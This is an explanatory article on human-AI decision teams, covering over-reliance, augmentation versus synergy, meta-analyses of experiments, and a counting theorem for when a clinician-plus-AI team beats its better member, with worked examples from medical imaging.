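# When AI decides better alone than with a person: over-reliance, explanations and the value of human review

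## What is being compared: the person, the AI and the two together

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a recommendation from an AI system and then makes the final decision. Some doctors, loan officers, recruiters and judges already work this way. The usual reason for keeping the person is that they can catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether people do catch them, and on how many of the AI's correct answers people change to wrong ones.

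In a typical study, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues asked 12 radiologists from across Italy to read 240 knee MRI scans and say whether each showed an abnormality. For half of the scans, the radiologist first entered a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers simulated the AI by supplying its answers, 80% of which were right.

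Each of these readings gives three answers to mark:

- **The person alone** is the radiologist's first diagnosis.
- **The AI alone** is the AI's recommendation, carried out as it stands, with nobody able to change it. No hospital has to work that way for researchers to measure it. They just mark the recommendations.
- **The human-AI team** is the final diagnosis, which the radiologist gives after seeing the AI's.

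In this research, "team" nearly always means that one party advises and the other decides.

### Who settles the correct answer

Here, a decision task is a question with a fixed set of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. For example, a knee is normal or abnormal, or a review is genuine or fake. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Both definitions depend on someone settling which answer is correct.

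The knee scans came from a collection of 1,370 examinations at Stanford, which Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018) described in *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging*. For most of the collection, they took the correct answer from the report in the patient's file. For 120 examinations, they used the majority label from three specialists, who could also see the patient's history and later scans. Even so, the specialists agreed only moderately on whether a scan was normal or abnormal, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.508, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was higher, at 0.800, on tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which is a more definite question. Surgery had not confirmed the answer in every case, so a radiologist counted as wrong in the experiment may sometimes only have disagreed with whoever wrote the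 original report.

*Deep convolutional neural network-based detection of meniscus tears* used a firmer standard by taking the surgeon's report as the correct answer, which limited the study to patients who had had the operation. Where experts set the answers by vote or by report, a gap of two or three points between a person and an AI deserves some suspicion.

### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical summary of 106 experiments, distinguishes two meanings of "the AI helped". Augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they also do better than the AI alone.

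Suppose a radiologist working alone gets 70 of 100 scans right, the AI gets 85 right, and the radiologist gets 80 right after seeing the AI's suggestions. The radiologist's improvement of ten scans is augmentation. Synergy would require the two together to get at least 86 right, beating the AI alone. In this example, a hospital that followed the AI's recommendations without review would have had five more correct diagnoses than the radiologist and AI together.

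In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The same experimenters used the same set-up, with an equally accurate AI, for identifying birds in photographs, and people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI improved people's scores in both tasks, which is augmentation, but only in the bird task did the two together beat both the person and the AI, which is synergy. The hotel reviews are closer to the usual result. Across 420 papers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that teams on average do better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two.

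The right test depends on whether the AI could act alone. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, the AI cannot act alone, and augmentation is what to measure. If the AI could act alone, augmentation is too easy a test, because a weak reader can improve greatly with a strong AI while the two together still do worse than the AI alone. Many experiments cannot detect this because they don't score the AI's answers separately. Of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 collection, only 171 included a score for the AI alone.

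Many papers call synergy "complementarity", but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for any team that beats the AI alone, regardless of how well the person would do alone.

### Eight ways a decision can go

Two teams can reach the same accuracy in very different ways. A person overrides the AI by making a final decision that differs from its recommendation, and two people who do so equally often can end up with very different accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a person overrides it three times. The team scores 100% if the overrides fall on the AI's three mistakes, but 40% if they fall on three of its correct answers.

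Hence three more terms, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, trace through 22 experimental studies:

- **Over-reliance** is following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong.
- **Under-reliance** is overriding the AI's recommendation when it is right.
- **Appropriate reliance** is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described that last goal to Knowable Magazine as getting the radiologist to accept the AI's answer whenever it is right and dismiss it whenever it is wrong. She called this "not necessarily easy". Reliance in this sense is behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so a nurse may distrust an alarm and still have to act on it.

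A yes-or-no decision has eight possible outcomes when the person's first judgement is included. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) proposed using these "reliance patterns" to measure the AI's influence on people. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) counted them in seven sets of medical decisions. The last column below gives its counts for the knee scans that radiologists diagnosed before seeing the AI's answer.

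| First judgement | AI | Final decision | Kind of reliance | Published name | Knee readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance, though the person had already made the same mistake | Detrimental reliance | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct override, against the person's own first answer too | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: the person keeps a mistake | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
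| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate: the AI's answer replaces a mistake | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance: the person gives up a right answer | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: the person drops an answer the AI shared | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
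| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate: everyone agrees | Beneficial reliance | 947 |

"Beneficial over-reliance" is a contradiction under the definitions above, but Campagner and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean giving up one's own judgement in favour of the machine's, whether or not that turns out well.

The counts in the table give all three scores. The radiologists' first diagnoses were right in 1,181 of 1,548 readings (76%), the AI's in 1,242 (80%) and the final diagnoses in 1,196 (77%). That is augmentation of about one point, without synergy. The radiologists correctly overrode the AI in 203 of the 306 readings it got wrong, but the final diagnoses were less accurate than the AI's because they also overrode it in 249 readings it got right. In nearly all of those 249, the radiologist had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. Campagner and colleagues use this kind of count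 to derive a theorem about when synergy is possible.

These counts are better as an illustration than as evidence of how well radiologists perform. They add up to more than the 1,440 readings that 12 people and 120 scans would give. Cabitza and colleagues also got a different result in the original analysis. They scored each radiologist separately, included the scans on which the AI's diagnosis came first, and reported that radiologists who saw the diagnosis without an explanation did better than the AI alone.

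### Why the first judgement has to be on record

Suppose the experimenters had shown the scan and the AI's diagnosis together from the start. They would then have known only what the AI recommended and what the radiologist finally decided, and the eight rows would have collapsed into four groups:

- 993 readings in which the radiologist followed a correct recommendation
- 103 in which the radiologist followed a wrong one
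- 203 correct overrides
- 249 wrong overrides

In 82 of the 103 cases where the AI's advice appears to have misled the radiologist, the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing it. Only the other 21 involved giving up a right answer. In 947 of the 993 cases where the AI appears to have helped, the radiologist had not needed its help. A separate group of radiologists working without the AI would show how well people do alone on average, but not which decisions the advice changed.

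Asking people for a first judgement may make them stick to it, and, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, many real workplaces never ask for an unaided answer. In the knee experiment, accuracy was higher on average when the AI's diagnosis came first, so a result from one arrangement may not carry over to the other. Most researchers accept these drawbacks, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people make the decision in steps.

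Every row of the table requires the correct answer, so the table can describe a decision only after that answer is known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, similarly argue that a radiologist cannot tell from a good record of synergy on past cases whether to believe the AI on the current one.

### Meehl and the broken leg

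Researchers were comparing human judgement with formulas long before AI could read scans. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether a clinician's judgement predicts better than a formula applied to the recorded facts. Only about 20 studies had made the comparison by then, and they favoured the formula. Later work has mostly agreed. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

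The case for combining a person with a formula rests on an example from Meehl. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in its data, so any sensible person would overrule it. More generally, a person who knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks should overrule it. But someone allowed to do so may start to see exceptions where there are none.

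Campagner and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any case in which the person's own judgement is right and the AI is wrong. The 223 knee readings that fit this definition are weaker evidence of special knowledge than they seem. The radiologists had only the scan, with no decisive extra fact about the patient. They were right 76% of the time and the AI was wrong 20% of the time, so about 233 such readings would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. People are often right where the AI is wrong, but recognising those cases is a separate skill.

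### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. When Bien and colleagues tested an AI on torn ligaments, it missed 24% of the tears while general radiologists missed 9%, but it raised false alarms on 3% of intact knees, compared with the radiologists' 7%. The better choice depends on how bad a missed tear is compared with a needless operation, and accuracy doesn't measure that. Ferrario and colleagues add that a team can improve on average while its errors fall more heavily on some groups of people, or improve only through so much checking that the gain is not worth the effort. However rare wrong diagnoses become, a hospital still has to decide who is responsible for them. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that an AI can be valuable to clinicians in ways that measures of reliance and task performance do not capture.

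## What experiments find on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect, which one experiment with 12 radiologists cannot show. For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only papers that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several kinds of advice or scored the decisions in more than one way.

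### How Hedges' g works

Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured the error in an estimate or the quality of a piece of writing. To combine results from these different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

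g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) ÷ standard deviation

The baseline is whatever the team is compared with, such as the person alone. J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that offsets the overestimation of effects in small experiments.

Suppose 20 radiologists working alone average 70 correct scans out of 100, another 20 working with an AI average 75, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. The gap of 5 scans is half a standard deviation. Multiplying 0.5 by J, the correction for small samples, which is about 0.98 for 40 people, gives an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the team did worse than the baseline.

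Converting g back into a number of scans requires the standard deviation. If the radiologists' scores had varied half as much, the same five-scan gap would have given a g of nearly 1.

### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

On average, teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is a fairly large augmentation effect. But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with an average g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The interval is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, and this one excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation were 10 points, as in the radiologist example, the team would be 2.3 points behind.

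The table shows how the result against the better of the two changed with the kind of experiment.

| Kind of comparison | Number | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger than the AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI stronger than the person | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
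| – choosing between two answers | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| – choosing among several categories | 180 | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
| – estimating a number | 24 | −0.81 | −1.20 to −0.43 |
| AI's advice came with an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI displayed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence displayed | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

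Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The team tended to beat both when people were better, but tended to fall between the two when the AI was better. A team whose score was the average of its members' scores could never beat the better member, so averaging can't explain the experiments in which the team beat both.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the two together did worse than the AI alone. In another, people were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the two together did better than either alone.

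A rough calculation from the accuracy scores suggests that people were much better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's in the bird task than in the review task. It assumes that their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that they kept any answer the AI agreed with. Their choice then affected accuracy only when exactly one of the two was right. In the review task, the AI was right in about seven in ten of these cases, but people chose correctly in only six in ten, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. In the bird task, always keeping their own answer would have been right in about six in ten of these cases, and people chose correctly in nearly nine in ten.

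That fits the suggestion, but two tasks are too few to establish it, and no experiment in the review was designed to test it. A stronger AI also leaves a person fewer mistakes to correct, which makes synergy harder.

Results also depended on the type of task. Creation tasks involved producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image, while decision tasks included estimating a number as well as choosing an answer. Results were better in creation tasks than in decision tasks by a statistically significant margin, although the gain in creation tasks was not distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work includes a good deal of routine filling-in that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Within decision tasks, losses were large for two-way choices and numerical estimates, but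 there was no loss on average when people chose among several categories.

Explanations and displayed confidence made no significant difference on average. Researchers had put much of their effort into these two features, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise them to shift that effort elsewhere.

### The dispute over the baseline

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies as *Peer Review Information*. One referee rejected the premise of the comparison, arguing that either the person or the AI usually dominates on average, so a team has little chance of beating the better one. People stay involved in bail decisions and radiology because of rare, costly mistakes that an average score can hide. The referee wrote that in software, an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a system.

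The authors replied with a list of experiments in which teams had outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. They also added the comparison with people alone, and a paragraph recommending scores that weight each error by the harm it does. These changes don't answer the objection, because the comparison with people alone also gives every error the same weight. But the referee offered no evidence that people catch the rare mistakes, and experiments of this size could hardly provide any. If such a mistake appeared in 1% of cases, only about a quarter of participants who judged 30 cases would see one.

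A second referee objected to the authors' use of "weak synergy" for a human-AI team that outperforms the person alone. The referee pointed out that people also do better with Google, Word and PowerPoint than without them, and that in a true synergy both sides benefit. The authors switched to "augmentation", as the referee suggested.

Another difficulty is that we learn only afterwards whether the person or the AI was better. Ferrario and colleagues criticise synergy for this reason, as an after-the-fact measure of accuracy. In the supplement to the 2024 review, teams had an average g of 0.30 against the AI alone across all 370 comparisons, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Always following the AI would therefore have done no better than the teams, and always leaving the decision to people would have done clearly worse. The teams did worse only when compared with whichever of the two turned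 out to be better in each experiment.

A hospital that has tested both its radiologists and its AI knows which to pick. If the AI is stronger, the relevant results are the 249 comparisons where that was the case, in which people working with AI did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation on average. Using the better of the two alone as the baseline is therefore too strict only for organisations that can't measure both before choosing.

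*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a different benchmark, based on how much useful information each party has that the other's decisions do not yet use. Unlike a comparison of scores, this benchmark shows whether the person has nothing to add to the AI's recommendation or knows something useful that the team fails to use.

### How much the average hides

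Even if teamwork had the same true effect everywhere, experiments would give somewhat different results, because each tests a limited number of people. The statistic I² estimates the share of the variation that this doesn't explain. It was 97.7% when teams were compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, so nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between the tasks, people and systems. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average loss.

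Teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone more often than the average suggests. They did so in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured the accuracy of decisions. A hospital that knew only the average could predict little about how well its own doctors would do with its own AI.

The average is fairly stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one experiment or paper is left out. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured results showing synergy. But smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which is a sign of publication bias, so the figure of 0.64 may be somewhat too high.

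The experiments' similarities also limit what they can show. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the review offers very little evidence about other arrangements. In 164 of the 370 comparisons, the participants were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay.

Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance:

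- Physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients. The two together were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- An AI classified the images it expected to judge better than a person would, and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

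The average over these three was positive, at 0.22, but its interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which leaves the question open.

Participants also had little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the studies in the same 74 papers treated their participants. The median number of cases was 30. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

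Teams that got feedback had an average g of 0.12 against the better of the person or the AI alone, and teams without it had −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its advice, the average was −0.31 without feedback and 0.3 with it, although the second figure rests on only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. Explanations may therefore do harm in some settings and good in others, even though experiments find that they make no difference on average.

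This evidence is suggestive at best, because none of the studies assigned feedback at random and those that gave it may have differed in other ways. As Berger and colleagues acknowledge, feedback helps less when it is slow or unreliable. A radiologist may wait weeks for an operation to settle a diagnosis, and the patient may never have one.

Most of the systems studied were simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and predated today's language models. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that the effect sizes describe that body of research and may not apply to current systems. Some of the review's figures pointed to improvement. The average effect of teaming, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, rose from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, and teams did much better with deep-learning systems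 (−0.02) than with simpler models (−0.59).

### Experiments with language models

The improvement has not carried over to newer systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released a second synthesis, limited to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It shares almost no studies with the first. People working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61). They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18), based on 171 comparisons from 54 experiments. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results changed the second average to −0.20.

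AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this synthesis, with limited checking. The authors reviewed 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include. The second AI found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so results on the latest models take longer to appear in it.

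Both averages are in the same direction as in the first review. Relative strength also mattered again, at least for augmentation. Teams outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was.

Other findings changed between the two reviews. Explanations made no significant difference in the first review but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the second. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with more synergy in the second review, while the first had too few experiments to tell. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in future experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that share one feature often share others.

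Individual experiments with language models do find synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved more problems than GPT-4o did alone. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 16. The people who gained the most questioned the AI actively and checked its answers. Most earlier experiments allowed less interaction, and participants usually saw one fixed recommendation.

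*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a similar result for managing stock. A conventional algorithm made a recommendation, a language model worked from it, and a person made the final decision, with an average score of 0.534. When the person and the language model each worked from the algorithm's recommendation without the other, the better of the two scored 0.484. The person already had the algorithm's help in that comparison, so the gain of about 10% measures what combining the person with a language model added.

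Syntheses of medical studies reach similar but less precise conclusions. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) reports that the AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed its work to the other.

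Clinical evidence on language models is thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured accuracy, and their pooled estimate was that clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to be useful. Two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment decisions together showed a clearer gain of 4.9 percentage points, though the result of a further study could plausibly fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

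Most of the 140 health care studies that *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed reported more favourable results than this, with benefits from teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance, with little evidence on what happened to patients.

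## When a team can beat its better member

Take a yes-or-no decision in which the AI recommends an answer and the person decides last. If the person accepts the recommendation, the team and the AI give the same answer, so they are right or wrong together. Their scores can differ only where the person overrides the AI. Overriding a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision, and overriding a right one removes one. So:

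team's correct decisions − AI's correct decisions = correct overrides − wrong overrides

The team beats the AI only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. A radiologist who corrects 50 of the AI's mistakes but changes 51 of its correct diagnoses ends up with one fewer correct diagnosis than the AI alone.

When there are more than two possible answers, a person can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged. Overrides raise the score only if they change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

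### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a person working alone is right in 75%. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated and that the person keeps the shared answer when the two agree.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 675 | 75 |
| **Person wrong** | 225 | 25 |

In the 25 cases where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so the person sees no disagreement that would prompt a second look. The team can therefore get at most 975 cases right.

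The person and the AI disagree in 300 cases, and the person is right in only 75 of them. If the person overrode the AI in all 300, the team would get 750 cases right, the same as the person alone. To beat the AI, the person has to override it mostly in the cases where the person is right.

Suppose the person overrides the AI 100 times and is right 40 times. That takes some skill, because choosing at random among the disagreements would give only about 25. But the team's score is 900 + 40 − 60 = 880, well above the person's 750 but below the AI's 900. In experiments with a stronger AI, the team usually scores between the two, and the example shows that this can happen even when people are fairly good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

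This person overrode the AI in 40 of the 75 cases where only the person was right (53%), and in 60 of the 225 where only the AI was right (27%). The person was twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. But the AI was right in three times as many of these cases as the person, so the person would have had to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one for the team to beat the AI alone.

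If the AI is instead right 98% of the time, the person is right in only 15 of the 260 disagreements, or 6%. To beat this AI, the person would have to be more than 16 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Even someone who caught all 15 mistakes would beat it only if they made no more than 14 wrong overrides.

If the person kept overriding at the old rates of 53% and 27%, they would make about 8 correct overrides and 65 wrong ones, and the team would score 923. That is 43 more than the team scored before the AI got better, but the team would now trail the AI by 57 instead of 20.

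### The theorem and seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner and colleagues turn this counting into a theorem with two conditions:

- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the person's first judgement against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the AI against the person's first judgement, the AI is right more often than not.

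If the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares, synergy occurs exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. Human correction makes the team outperform the AI, and algorithmic correction makes it outperform the person. When the AI is stronger, human correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI must also beat the weaker person. When the person is stronger, algorithmic correction is enough.

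People do sometimes abandon a shared answer, and the general form of the theorem allows for this. It uses three quantities:

- the gain from siding with the person, which is right decisions minus wrong ones where the person's answer prevailed over the AI's
- the gain from siding with the AI, which is the same difference where the AI's answer prevailed
- the loss from leaving shared answers, which is the number of right shared answers dropped minus the number of wrong ones dropped

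Synergy occurs exactly when each of the two gains is larger than the loss. The proof uses only counting and assumes nothing about how people think or whether their mistakes resemble the AI's. The theorem therefore identifies which decisions to count, but it can't explain why people override badly.

Campagner and colleagues counted the outcomes of seven sets of medical decisions, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. The AI was real for the colorectal videos and the spinal X-rays and simulated for the rest. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The last two columns compare how often the clinician was right across all disagreements with the AI and across only those where the clinician overrode it.

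| Decisions | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Clinician right, all disagreements | Clinician right, when overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% |
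| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% |

The team beat its better member in the last three sets, where the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was stronger and human correction failed. Algorithmic correction worked in all seven.

In 440 of the knee readings, radiologists kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. They were right in 202 and wrong in 238. Adding the 12 times they abandoned an answer they shared with the AI gives the 203 correct and 249 wrong overrides in the earlier table. Wrong overrides outnumber correct ones by 46, or 3% of the readings, which is the whole gap between the AI and the team.

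The last two columns separate skill at choosing when to override the AI from being right in many disagreements to begin with. The radiologists were right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they overrode the AI, so they chose little better than chance. The clinicians reading heart tracings chose better, raising their share from 32% to 41%, but they started too low to reach half. In the colitis set, the clinicians showed little skill at choosing and achieved synergy mainly because they were already right in most disagreements. Only the colorectal and spinal sets combine a high starting share with a large improvement from choosing.

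The general form of the theorem is also needed for the spinal set, because clinicians abandoned an answer they shared with the AI 26 times. Of those answers, 16 had been right and 10 wrong, a net loss of 6. The gains from siding with the clinician (36) and from siding with the AI (33) were both much larger, so there was still synergy. However, this set has only 288 decisions. The spinal, ECG and knee totals are also all larger than the stated numbers of clinicians and cases would give, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

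### Is there a "dominance trap"?

Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four unsuccessful sets a "dominance trap". They suggest that a much stronger AI can prevent synergy by discouraging people from correcting it.

Their own counts point to a different cause. In the four unsuccessful sets, where clinicians faced a stronger AI, those who were right when it was wrong still kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. The figure was no higher in the successful sets, at 90% for the spinal X-rays, 78% for colitis and 64% for the colorectal videos.

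Clinicians in the four unsuccessful sets fell short because they kept their own mistakes. When only the AI was right, they stuck with their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time, compared with 19% for the spinal X-rays and 23% for the colorectal videos. The colitis clinicians kept theirs 66% of the time but still achieved synergy, because they were better than the AI to begin with.

On this evidence, the trap is mostly arithmetic, like the shortfall with the 98% AI in the 1,000-case example. The seven sets involved different clinicians and tasks, so they can't rule out that a strong AI also makes people passive. To test that, researchers would need to give the same clinicians AIs of different strengths.

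The same paper shows that a team can have either appropriate reliance or synergy without the other. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people follow the AI more often than not when only it is right, and keep their own answer more often than not when only they are right. The person in the 1,000-case example meets both conditions, following the AI in 165 of 225 cases and keeping their own answer in 40 of 75, but still does worse than the AI. The colitis clinicians didn't follow the AI often enough when only it was right, yet the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone. A hospital that tracks only whether its doctors usually respond correctly to the AI could therefore misjudge whether they improve on it.

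### Why shared mistakes lower the ceiling

In the 1,000-case example, the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. In practice, both are likely to make mistakes on a blurred scan or a misleading question. The correlation between their errors is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and rises the more they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured a correlation of 0.41 between people and current language models. Putting that figure into the example with the 90% AI changes it as follows:

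| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right | 75 | 22 |
| Only the AI is right | 225 | 172 |
| Both are wrong | 25 | 78 |
| Most the team can get right | 975 | 922 |

Neither party has become less accurate, but the possible gain over the AI has fallen from 75 cases to 22. The person is now right in 11% of the remaining disagreements, down from 25%. To beat the AI, the person would have to be about eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, up from three times. If the person were wrong in all 100 of the cases that the AI got wrong, the team could not beat the AI, however well the person chose between the two answers.

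*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) concludes that health systems should judge a clinical AI partly by whether its failures overlap with those of their own clinicians. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate systems would then prefer the one whose mistakes its doctors are more likely to notice.

The 0.41 comes from 3,957 questions about overseeing AI, such as whether an AI system's plan is unsafe or whether it is being deceptive. The most common answer among three online workers was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to take would have scored 78.0%. Sonnet's errors were more similar to those of Google's Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60, so a person was a more useful partner for either model than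 the other model.

That potential shrank when people saw the AI's suggestions. Shi and colleagues showed some workers up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested separately, the workers' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. At that rate, even someone who always chose correctly between the workers' answers and Sonnet's would be right only about 72% of the time. The workers' overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The researchers did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

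### How far apart the two can be

Correlation also limits how much the person and the AI can differ in accuracy if the team is to beat its better member. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Five image-recognition systems sorted the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two judges at a time, accounting for each judge's confidence.

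This correlation is between the judges' underlying confidence in each label, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.41 for right and wrong answers. It was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

In the model, each judge has a signal strength, which is how clearly that judge's scores separate the right label from the wrong ones, relative to noise. If the person's strength is h, the machine's is m and the correlation is ρ, then:

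(combined strength)² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Combining two equally strong judges multiplies their strength by √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between them. The combination is no stronger than either judge alone at a correlation of 1, 8% stronger at 0.7 (as for two people), and 20% stronger at 0.4 (as for a person and a machine).

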